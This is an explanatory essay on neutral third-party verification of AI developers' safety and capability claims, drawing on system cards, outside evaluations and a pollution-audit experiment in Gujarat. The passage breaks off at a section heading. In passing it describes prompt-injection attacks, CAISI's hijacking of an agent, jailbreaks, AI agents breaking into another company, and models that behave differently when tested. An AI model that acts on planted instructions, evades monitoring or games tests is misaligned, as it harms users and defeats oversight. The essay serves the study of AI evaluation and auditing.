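# Neutral third-party verification of AI developers' safety claims

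## What developers claim about their models, and who checks

Companies that build large AI models publish statements about what those models can do and how dangerous they are. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, issue these statements with each major release. Customers, insurers and governments use them to decide how far to trust the product. The companies also run most of the tests behind the statements. In third-party verification, an organisation that is neither the developer nor its customer checks a statement and reports whether it is true. The verification is neutral if that organisation gains nothing from either answer.

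A capability claim is a developer's statement about what a model can or cannot do, for instance that it cannot replace an expert in designing a new pathogen. A safety claim is a statement that a model, a safeguard or a company practice keeps some risk acceptably low. Both kinds of claim depend on someone running a test, interpreting the result and drawing a conclusion.

### A capability claim: Claude Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons

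On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations: Claude Fable 5.1 for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic claims in its *System Card* (2026) that Mythos 5.1 stays below a threshold it calls CB-2. A model crosses that threshold if a well-resourced team developing a new chemical or biological weapon could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

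Anthropic had experts in virology, biosecurity and chemical defence work through weapons scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and score its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists rated the model about level with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. In another exercise, five PhD-level biologists, paired with experts in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Anthropic also ran two automated tests with the biotechnology firm Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model had to predict how RNA sequences behave and design better ones. Compared with 57 people who had done the same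 task before, it scored above the 90th percentile on prediction and above the 75th on design.

On the crop exercise and the RNA task alone, a reader could suspect that the model had crossed the threshold. The conclusion depends on how Anthropic interprets the evidence. Anthropic treats the automated scores as necessary but insufficient, and relies heavily on what the experts noticed while they worked. The model rarely offered an idea they did not already have. It kept returning to the same design, gave over-optimistic plans until challenged, and sometimes misreported the literature in ways that only a specialist would catch. Anthropic concludes, "with some uncertainty", that such a model cannot replace scarce experts. One reason for the uncertainty, which matters to any outside checker, is that the experts mostly used an earlier version of the model without its safeguards. Anthropic suspects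 that this version shows the weaknesses more strongly than the released one. If so, the experts' observations make the released model seem less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

Anthropic also sets the threshold its models are measured against. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the company had reworded this threshold, CB-2. It used to cover any model that could significantly help people trying to make a novel weapon, but now covers only a model that could replace a scarce specialist, which is harder to do. Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy document and a clarification in its system card. Someone who reran every test and got the same scores would not have examined the choice of threshold.

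### A safety claim: GPT-6 Astra and hidden instructions

Two days after the Claude release, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) claims that Astra is the company's most robust model yet against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in a place such as a web page or an e-mail, hoping that an AI agent will follow them and hand over data or move money.

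In OpenAI's in-house test, the model withstood an average of 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23%. OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan, a firm that builds tools for attacking AI systems. Gray Swan tried 1,810 curated attacks. With 15 attempts at each scenario, attackers succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

Both tests support the comparative claim, but they give quite different impressions of how often Astra fails. A reader who sees only 99.79% will think the problem is nearly solved. The in-house figure is an average over queries, while Gray Swan's is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts gets through, on a different set of attacks. The outside figure is also useful because OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and uses GPT-Red in its in-house test too, so part of the high score may reflect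 that training. A bank can't tell from either figure whether 8.5% is low enough for an agent that can make payments.

Outside readers have questioned before whether a developer's test results support its conclusions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* describes a recurring pattern in Anthropic's card for that earlier model, in which reassuring conclusions rely on comparisons or tests that the card's other findings put in doubt. It also calls the card thorough and frank about its limits, and does not argue that the model was unsafe. The difficulty is not limited to one company. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results are very informative outside the specific settings of the test.

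When developers can't argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, they often argue that safeguards keep the risk low. For CB-1, a lower threshold that concerns help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as capable and argues that filters, access controls, a bug bounty and protection against theft make the catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible". Some evidence is also never published. Anthropic's claim that AI has not yet doubled the pace of the company's research rests partly on internal measures, many of which it removed from the published version of its risk report as sensitive. Outsiders can't examine the withheld measures, though they can dispute the interpretation of the RNA test.

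### The documents

A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a new model, describing the model's capabilities, the tests, the safeguards and the decision to release. Anthropic uses the term *risk report* for a document that covers all of its models at a given date and explains how capabilities, threats and protections relate to one another. The August 2026 report describes the situation as of 15 July. A *safety framework* is a standing policy that defines thresholds of dangerous capability and what the company will do when a model reaches one. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level for cyberattack capability.

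A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation wrote safety cases long before AI developers did. A risk report can take a similar form. In February 2026, Anthropic devoted a report to arguing that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. A checker can go through such an argument and test whether each step is supported.

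### Evaluation, verification and audit

People use "evaluation", "verification" and "assessment" loosely, which makes developers look better because "independently evaluated" sounds like "independently confirmed". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms separately. *Evaluation* is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. *Verification* is confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as the stated amount of computing power used in training. *Assessment* covers both.

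An *audit* is more demanding for everyone involved. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. For leading AI developers, Brundage and colleagues add that the auditor must be a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. They grade these audits on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels.

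Gray Swan evaluated Astra. Verification would mean confirming that the version Gray Swan attacked behaves like the version customers now use. An auditor might also check whether OpenAI ran tests it didn't report, who approved the release, and whether the documented safeguards exist in the product. A model can pass a sound evaluation while the company's claim about it remains unverified, and most of what developers now publish as outside testing is evaluation that leaves the claim unverified.

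### Four ways of checking

A developer can check its own claims. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. Its staff know the model and can test versions that no outsider sees, but they also work for a company that wants to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early, and a tendency in close-knit groups to keep doubts quiet. Self-checking does yield unwelcome findings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists as one of its seven headline points that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and in the summer of 2026 Anthropic raised its own estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". Outsiders still cannot tell how many other unwelcome findings developers have not published.

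A developer can also commission an assessor, as OpenAI did with Gray Swan. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, and its findings were consistent with the company's view that the risk from automated AI research was low. Commissioned evaluations bring outside expertise and some independence. But the developer chooses the assessor and agrees on the terms with it, which worries experts, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

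Opponents such as rivals, litigants and campaign groups check a developer's claims because they stand to gain if the claims fail. The state of California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general alleged some 80 incidents of "loss of control", as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Rivals have so far been gentler with each other. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* describes an exchange in August 2025 in which each company ran its own tests on the other's public models. Anthropic found "concerning behavior", especially around misuse, in two OpenAI models, and OpenAI found that Claude 4 models did less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Each company had a commercial reason to look hard, but both had agreed to the exercise and let the other test their models with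 some safeguards relaxed. The exchange is therefore little evidence of what a rival would find without the developer's agreement, or how fairly it would report.

The remaining possibility is a neutral body with no stake in whether the claim holds up. Government institutes come closest at present. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two security flaws that it at first thought were useless to an attacker, but when it combined them with a way of hijacking the AI agent, the attack worked about half the time. This is good evidence that a neutral tester can find what a developer's own team missed, but weaker evidence about neutral verification in general, because OpenAI volunteered for the test and the account of its success is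 OpenAI's own.

### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Almost every document in this field uses the word "adversarial", which has two largely unrelated meanings. To AI engineers, adversarial testing, usually called red-teaming, means attacking a model by writing prompts that try to make it misbehave or planting instructions for it to come across. To lawyers, a procedure is adversarial when opposing parties gather and present the evidence and a passive judge decides between them, whether or not anyone tests a model.

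Attacking a model is different from opposing its developer. OpenAI's in-house red team attacks OpenAI's models every day but has no quarrel with the company, and CAISI's engineers broke into ChatGPT Agent as partners. A plaintiff's lawyer reading a developer's internal e-mails opposes the developer but attacks no model. "Red-teaming" is therefore the better word for attacks on a model, whoever carries them out, and "opposed evaluation" for a test by someone who wants the claim to fail. The distinction matters in practice because a company can truthfully say that its model underwent rigorous adversarial testing even if nobody with a reason to doubt the company took part.

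### From verifiable claims to outside assessors

In 2020 Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and several dozen colleagues published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They complained that developers had issued many ethical principles but given outsiders few ways to check whether developers followed them. They proposed ways to make claims verifiable, including third-party audits, red-teaming exercises, bounties for people who find safety flaws, shared records of incidents, and technical measures such as audit trails and secure hardware.

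Outside testing of leading models began in earnest with GPT-4 in 2023, when OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. Some readers took the result for an audit, but METR rejected that description. It said its work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to share its findings outside the companies and no formal expectation that they would affect release. The testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version, which had improved in some of the areas that limited earlier versions. OpenAI disclosed both of these testing restrictions in its system card.

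Governments became involved next, when Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in late 2023. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI promised the American institute early access to its next major model, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The two bodies have since become the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. Their access to models remained voluntary, but Brundage and colleagues credit their tests with finding problems that developers fixed before release.

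AI developers turned to private assessors in autumn 2026, after a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and other developers admitted to incidents of their own. In September Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Leading developers also pledged outside assessment in the White House accord, a voluntary agreement they signed that month. Reuters reported that Anthropic gave six METR employees employee-level access in October. On 16 November OpenAI signed with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's September promise.

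## When a claim needs an impartial check

Neutral evaluators are too scarce to check every claim, so somebody has to decide which claims they should check. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification bodies, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI systems. OpenAI's launch post for Astra alone lists some 40 test scores.

The case for an impartial check of a particular claim rests on four premises:

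1. The developer gains if people believe the claim.
2. Outsiders cannot check it for themselves.
3. A mistake about it would be costly.
4. A competent neutral body exists that can check it.

A neutral check is mostly a waste of money if the developer has nothing to gain, anyone can run the test, or a mistake would do little harm. If a claim does need a neutral check but no competent neutral body exists, the need remains but nobody can meet it.

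### Claims that fail a premise

Developers sometimes publish findings that hurt them, such as OpenAI's admission that Astra is harder to monitor. Companies rarely invent bad news about themselves, so a neutral body can add little in these cases, except perhaps by checking whether the news is worse than the company admits. But it isn't always obvious whether a result helps or hurts the developer. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, announces a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A security customer may read that as an advertisement. Developers benefit from high scores when they sell a model and from low ones when they argue that it is safe to release, so a checker has to know which argument a score is meant to support.

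Many claims about public models don't need an appointed checker, because anyone with an account and a budget can test them. For example, TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran its own tests on Astra and scored it 61 on its general index, level with the model it replaced. A reader who doubts that score can pay for access and run other tests.

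Public access has limits. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outsiders who test its models, and that developers' policies often discouraged such testing. The public model may also differ from the one the developer tested. OpenAI notes that it ran its evaluations in a research environment or through its API, and that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly. Outsiders also cannot reproduce tests on a version without safeguards, the version that matters most for claims about dangerous capabilities.

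Some claims hardly matter if they are wrong. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 0.84 on a test of reading string-quartet scores, against 0.19 for its predecessor. A music librarian who relies on that figure and finds it false has lost an afternoon of work. But a false claim that a model cannot help design a pathogen could go unnoticed until someone uses the model to design one, and the people harmed may never have heard of the company.

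Claims about biological weapons easily meet the first three premises, but the fourth is harder to meet. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with Astra before release and narrowed its assessment to fit, but then got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* recommends accrediting evaluators and brokering their relationships with AI companies, which might eventually increase the supply of competent checks. Until then, a hurried check can do harm if readers mistake it for a thorough one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than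 people". Where no competent check exists, the developer should call its claim unverified, and the people relying on it should treat it that way.

### How much a pass is worth

An example with invented numbers shows what a good checker adds. Suppose developers make 1,000 safety claims, of which 800 are true and 200 are false. Two checkers each pass 95% of the true claims they examine, but the lenient one also passes 60% of the false claims, while the strict one passes 10%.

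| | Lenient checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| True claims passed (of 800) | 760 | 760 |
| False claims passed (of 200) | 120 | 20 |
| Chance that a passed claim is true | 760/880, about 86% | 760/780, about 97% |
| Chance that a failed claim is true | 40/120, about 33% | 40/220, about 18% |

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. Before any check, the odds that a claim is true are 4 to 1. A pass multiplies them by the checker's pass rate for true claims divided by its pass rate for false ones. For the lenient checker that ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, which raises the odds to about 6 to 1. For the strict checker it is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, which raises them to 38 to 1. Both checkers pass 95% of true claims, so the difference comes entirely from how often they pass false ones, which a reader of the final certificate usually can't see. A reader who knows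 only that the checker is equally likely to be either of the two should put the probability that the claim is true at about 92% after a pass, which is too high if the checker was lenient and too low if it was strict.

The same formula shows why the developer's gain matters. If a developer would announce a claim whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 and the announcement leaves belief at 80%. Real developers sometimes hold back claims or publish bad news, so their announcements provide some evidence. But the more a company gains from being believed, the weaker that evidence is.

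Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose relying on a false claim does 100 units of harm, and wrongly rejecting a true one (by delaying a sound product, say) does 5. Believing every claim then does an average of 20 units of harm per claim. The lenient checker reduces this to 12.2, and the strict one to 2.2. If relying on a false claim does only 1 unit of harm, as with the string quartets, believing everything does 0.2 units on average and using the strict checker does 0.22. The strict checker is slightly worse in this case, even if it is free, because the harm from occasionally rejecting true claims outweighs the harm it prevents by catching false ones.

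Real claims are less precise than these. There is no clear point at which "low, but still not negligible" becomes false. Also, nobody has measured the pass rates of any actual AI assessor.

### Producing evidence and judging it

An outsider can help in two ways. In *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research complains that people keep confusing them. *Fact generation* is producing new evidence, for example by running a test. *Evidence analysis* is judging what the existing evidence, much of it the developer's own, shows about a risk. Shlegeris counts the dangerous-capability tests of METR and the UK AI Security Institute as fact generation, along with attempts to break into a company's computer systems to test their security.

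His examples of evidence analysis include METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The Anthropic report argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own was very low, much the same case Anthropic later made for Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR and a separate review team inside Anthropic also saw evidence that the published report left out. According to Anthropic, both agreed with its risk estimate but doubted some of the arguments and evidence behind it. A test score could not have shown that the reviewers accepted the conclusion despite finding some of its support weak.

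Shlegeris thinks that the two jobs call for different skills and perhaps different organisations. He expects the company to report most of the facts in any serious risk analysis, and outsiders to produce only a small share. Whoever judges the whole case will then be several steps removed from whoever ran a particular test, and he sees little point in having the people who attack a company's security work for the body that weighs the overall risk. He finds it "pretty weird" that papers such as that of Brundage and colleagues combine the two jobs. His point about skills is persuasive, but an analyst who can't order a new test has to take the developer's facts as given, while an auditor who does both jobs can test the system when an argument looks suspicious. A separate analyst would at least need the right to ask someone else for a test.

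If outsiders can produce only a few of the facts, they should produce the ones whose value depends on how hard the tester tried. Suppose a company states in a system card that expert graders gave the model a median score of 2. To make that false, someone has to misreport a record, and a later reader of the files could expose the lie. Suppose the company also states that its testers attacked a safeguard for two weeks and found no way through. That can be true even if the safeguard has many flaws, if the testers were few or had reason to hope they would find nothing. The files would not show what a more determined attacker would have found.

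A successful attack is different because anyone can run it again. Most safety claims rest on failed attempts to break something, which are harder to verify. The tester should be someone who would be pleased to find a flaw. Employees may well feel that way, but outsiders can't tell, and an outside tester paid by the developer may have [its own reasons for not trying too hard].

### What developers want from outside assessment

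Developers describe a more modest role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes its members' practice in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) and gives outside assessment three functions. For *confirmation*, assessors check the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or tracing its reasoning from results to conclusions. For *robustness*, they apply their own methods, which may include attacking the safeguards. For *supplementation*, they lend the developer expertise or staff for its internal tests. The Forum writes that all three complement internal safety work but "do not replace" it, since internal teams know their systems far better.

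That is fair, since an outsider with four days and temporary access to a model can't do what a company's own staff do over months of training. But the Forum also lets developers decide when to call in an assessor and how deep the assessor may go. That is natural when the assessor supplements the company's own work, as a consultant would, but when the assessor is meant to confirm the developer's claims, it lets the developer choose which of its claims are checked. Supplementation doesn't check claims, and the Forum itself calls it "less about evaluating claims". Yet a system card can list a biosecurity firm that helped design an internal test beside one that tried to prove the company wrong.

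The Forum acknowledges that each method has limits. Rerunning a test may require a nearly identical version of the model and complete records of the original procedure, which are often hard to get. Reviewers of methods cannot catch errors that arise only in running the test. Reviewers of safety documents see the company's intended design, which may differ from what its engineers built.

OpenAI followed the confirmation route with gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter. It wanted to know whether a malicious user could train the model further to a dangerous level of capability in biology or cyberattack. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the major laboratories have the equipment and expertise for such an experiment. OpenAI therefore did the training itself and spent several weeks taking outside assessors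 through its methods and results. It changed the final procedure on their advice and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations. This approach is sensible when the fourth premise fails for fact generation and holds for evidence analysis. However, it meant that OpenAI, which stood to gain from a low score, ran a test whose result depends on the tester's effort. The assessors could judge whether OpenAI's attempt looked serious, but not how far a more determined attempt would have got.

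### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A capability claim from September 2026 shows what a neutral body can add by producing the facts itself. The ARC Prize Foundation builds tests meant to show where AI still falls short of human learning. Its ARC-AGI-3 test gives a model unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and humans can solve all of them. The score reflects how efficiently a model uses its actions compared with those people. Anyone can play 25 of the games, but ARC Prize keeps others semi-private and bases its main results on them.

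The dispute began before Astra was a product. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI blamed the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what it remembers, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July. ARC Prize's standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two features that its own products use. One retains the reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize had deliberately kept its harness minimal so that models would compete on equal terms and their weaknesses would show.

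When Astra came out on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it on two harnesses and published everything the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% on the standard harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% on a "Provider Adapter" harness that uses OpenAI's context management, at a cost of $18,817. The gap was widest at the "low" reasoning setting, where Astra scored 17.5% on the standard harness and 98.0% on the Provider Adapter.

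OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A model saturates a test when it scores so high that a better model could not score noticeably higher. That is accurate on the Provider Adapter harness, but on the standard harness Astra missed more than a third of the possible score. OpenAI's results table listed Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. OpenAI explained in a footnote that Astra had used OpenAI's harness with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance". Others repeated the comparison without the footnote, including TNW, which admits this about its own launch coverage and points out that the like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, still an enormous jump.

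ARC Prize confirmed OpenAI's number on games that the public cannot see, which OpenAI could not have done convincingly alone. It also supplied the second number, which allowed the only fair comparison with Sol. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because the games are closed puzzles with fixed rules and represent little of the real world's complexity. Its leaderboard now labels the harness behind each ARC-AGI-3 result.

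The neutral body did not get everything right by itself. OpenAI, which wanted a higher score, found and documented the features of the standard harness that held its models back, and five weeks later ARC Prize was reporting results both ways. Same-day publication also did not stop the mismatched comparison from spreading. ARC Prize itself wrote in its summary that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, but did not mention that this was on the Provider Adapter harness. OpenAI's launch post quotes a member of the foundation saying much the same.

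A buyer comparing Astra with a rival model wants the score from the standard harness, but someone estimating how dangerous a model could be wants the highest score anyone can get out of it, since an attacker has no reason to use a bare harness. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on the test but completed all the levels with a harness that Nvidia built.

OpenAI had a strong reason to ask why Sol scored so badly on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, and the cause turned out to be two settings. A developer whose model scores badly on a test of weapons knowledge has much less reason to look for settings that would triple the score. The ARC-AGI-3 episode shows how much effort can change a score, and why an outsider should test whether a low score on a dangerous capability can be raised. It doesn't suggest that OpenAI neglects to look for such settings in its safety tests.

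ARC Prize's table also helps readers interpret a change in OpenAI's reported scores. TNW reported that Fortune compared archived copies of the Astra launch post and found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publication. Astra's hallucination rate on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy checked the system card for the test's method and found that it omitted even the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI offered a more innocent explanation, that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. Readers cannot tell whether this explains the changes to the internal test result, but they can compare the ARC-AGI-3 score with ARC Prize's table. OpenAI's draft for journalists gave 98.6%, which the table lists for Astra at maximum reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter harness, alongside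 the 99.9% for the setting two steps lower. OpenAI probably switched to the score from the best run.

### Whether evaluation science is good enough

A sceptic can accept all four premises and still object that nobody knows how to do the checking, and evaluators largely agree. Reuel told NPR in September 2026 that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that adding tools to a model, and then combining several agents, introduces new sources of variation at each step. "It's a mess," she said. Conrad Stosz of the evaluation nonprofit Transluce said it was hard to tell at any given time whether evaluations were sufficient. Developers concede some of this too. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an Anthropic paper from November 2026 which argues that single questions and refusal rates may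 not reveal how a model behaves over a long conversation. Some models also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

These admissions are credible because they come from people who make their living from evaluation, but the same people's assurances deserve a little more caution. Stosz called evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about safety. Alex Mallen, the Redwood researcher who doubts that results hold outside test settings, nonetheless said there was "pretty strong evidence" that current AI systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. NPR's report does not describe that evidence.

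A pass is weaker evidence when the science behind the tests is weak. If the checker in the earlier example still passed 95% of true claims but, for lack of good tests, also passed 80% of false ones, a pass would raise belief only from 80% to about 83%. A certificate from such a checker is nearly worthless, and it becomes dangerous when readers treat it as if it came from a strict one. The sceptic is therefore right about broad assurances such as "this model is safe", which no assessor can now confirm.

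The science of testing AI safety is weak, but that undermines the developer's claim before it undermines the checker. If no available test can establish that a model would behave well in the world, the company doesn't know it either, and an outsider can say so without inventing a better test. This kind of evidence analysis can show that a conclusion goes further than the data even when nobody knows the right conclusion. A checker with access can also confirm narrower facts without a mature science, such as that the company ran the tests it reports or that the safeguard in its documents is switched on in the product. Checkers can currently refute safety claims much more reliably than they can establish them. For example, one working attack refutes a claim that a safeguard cannot be broken, however primitive the methods used to find it.

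*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes a more hostile criticism, that this arrangement itself favours the companies. It argues that in a field where experts disagree about the size of the danger and how to make AI safe, evaluations move the burden of proof away from the developers. If a model is held back only when outsiders find a fault, and their tools are poor, most models will be released. The criticism is strong wherever a developer may release a model unless the checker objects. It is much weaker if the developer has to produce evidence that satisfies the checker, because poor tools then leave the claim unproven and the model unreleased. That rule would also hold back models that are in fact safe, and a government would have to judge whether the possible harm was bad enough to justify it.

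## What makes a checker impartial

If a developer can't release a model until a checker accepts its evidence, it has a strong reason to look for a checker who is easy to please. A checker is impartial if it does equally well whichever answer it gives. That takes five things, and a checker can have some without the others:

- It has no stake in the result, such as shares in the developer, a bonus that depends on the developer's success, or a rival product.
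- Someone other than the developer chose it.
- The developer doesn't pay it, or pays on terms that the developer doesn't control.
- The developer can't narrow the scope of the check. The checker decides what to examine, or a law or common standard does.
- It doesn't expect a job or another contract from the developer.

Some threats to impartiality are hard to see from outside. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many people with the skills to assess AI models come from AI companies and may still hold shares they cannot yet sell. An assessor may also get most of its income from one company's contracts, or have staff who hope to work there later. Such ties can weaken an assessment without any fraud if they lead people to look a little less hard for problems.

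An impartial checker can still be bad at checking, and its efforts to stay impartial can make it worse. Bias and lack of skill can both lead a checker to pass a false claim, but more time and better tools help only with lack of skill. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) describes an early test of Anthropic's models by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose testers shared few details of their approach with the company to remain impartial. After seeing the results, Anthropic concluded that sharing more beforehand would have "helped ARC be more successful in identifying concerning behavior". Anthropic has an interest in this view, since developers generally prefer closer contact with their testers, but it is plausible. Testers who talk to nobody at the company may never learn that they have misunderstood its model.

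Impartiality also differs from being an outsider. A rival is an outsider but gains if the claim fails, while an assessor with a desk in the developer's office could meet all five conditions if a government sent and paid them. A rule against past contact with developers would exclude most of the people who can do the work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

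### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on selection and payment comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996 Gujarat had required its dirtier plants to submit a yearly pollution audit. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the water and air, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator.

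Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify those it caught cheating, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying about 24,000 (some $480) for an audit, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

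The researchers randomly put about half of the 473 eligible plants in two regions under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same spots and typically ten days later. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy, as judged by these back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Towards the end of that year the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning their auditors.

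Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particulate matter, the dust and droplets in chimney smoke. The back-checks found that 59% of readings exceeded that limit. Most of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, so they complied without looking suspiciously low.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
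| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still put suspiciously many readings just under the particulate limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules than when it worked for a paying client who controlled the job. The false reports therefore did not come from a few bad firms that stricter vetting could have excluded.

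The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few very dirty plants contribute a lot to that difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the penalties, which gave plants just over the limit little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. The researchers estimate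 that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

The experiment introduced all the changes together, so it can't isolate the effect of each one. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation just when the accuracy bonuses began, so the bonuses probably helped, but the researchers did not assign them at random. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody re-measured their work, auditors could collect a higher fee and carry on as before. If plants still hired their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with back-checks. And randomly assigned auditors still couldn't take proper samples if the fee didn't cover the cost.

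### Which parts carry over to AI

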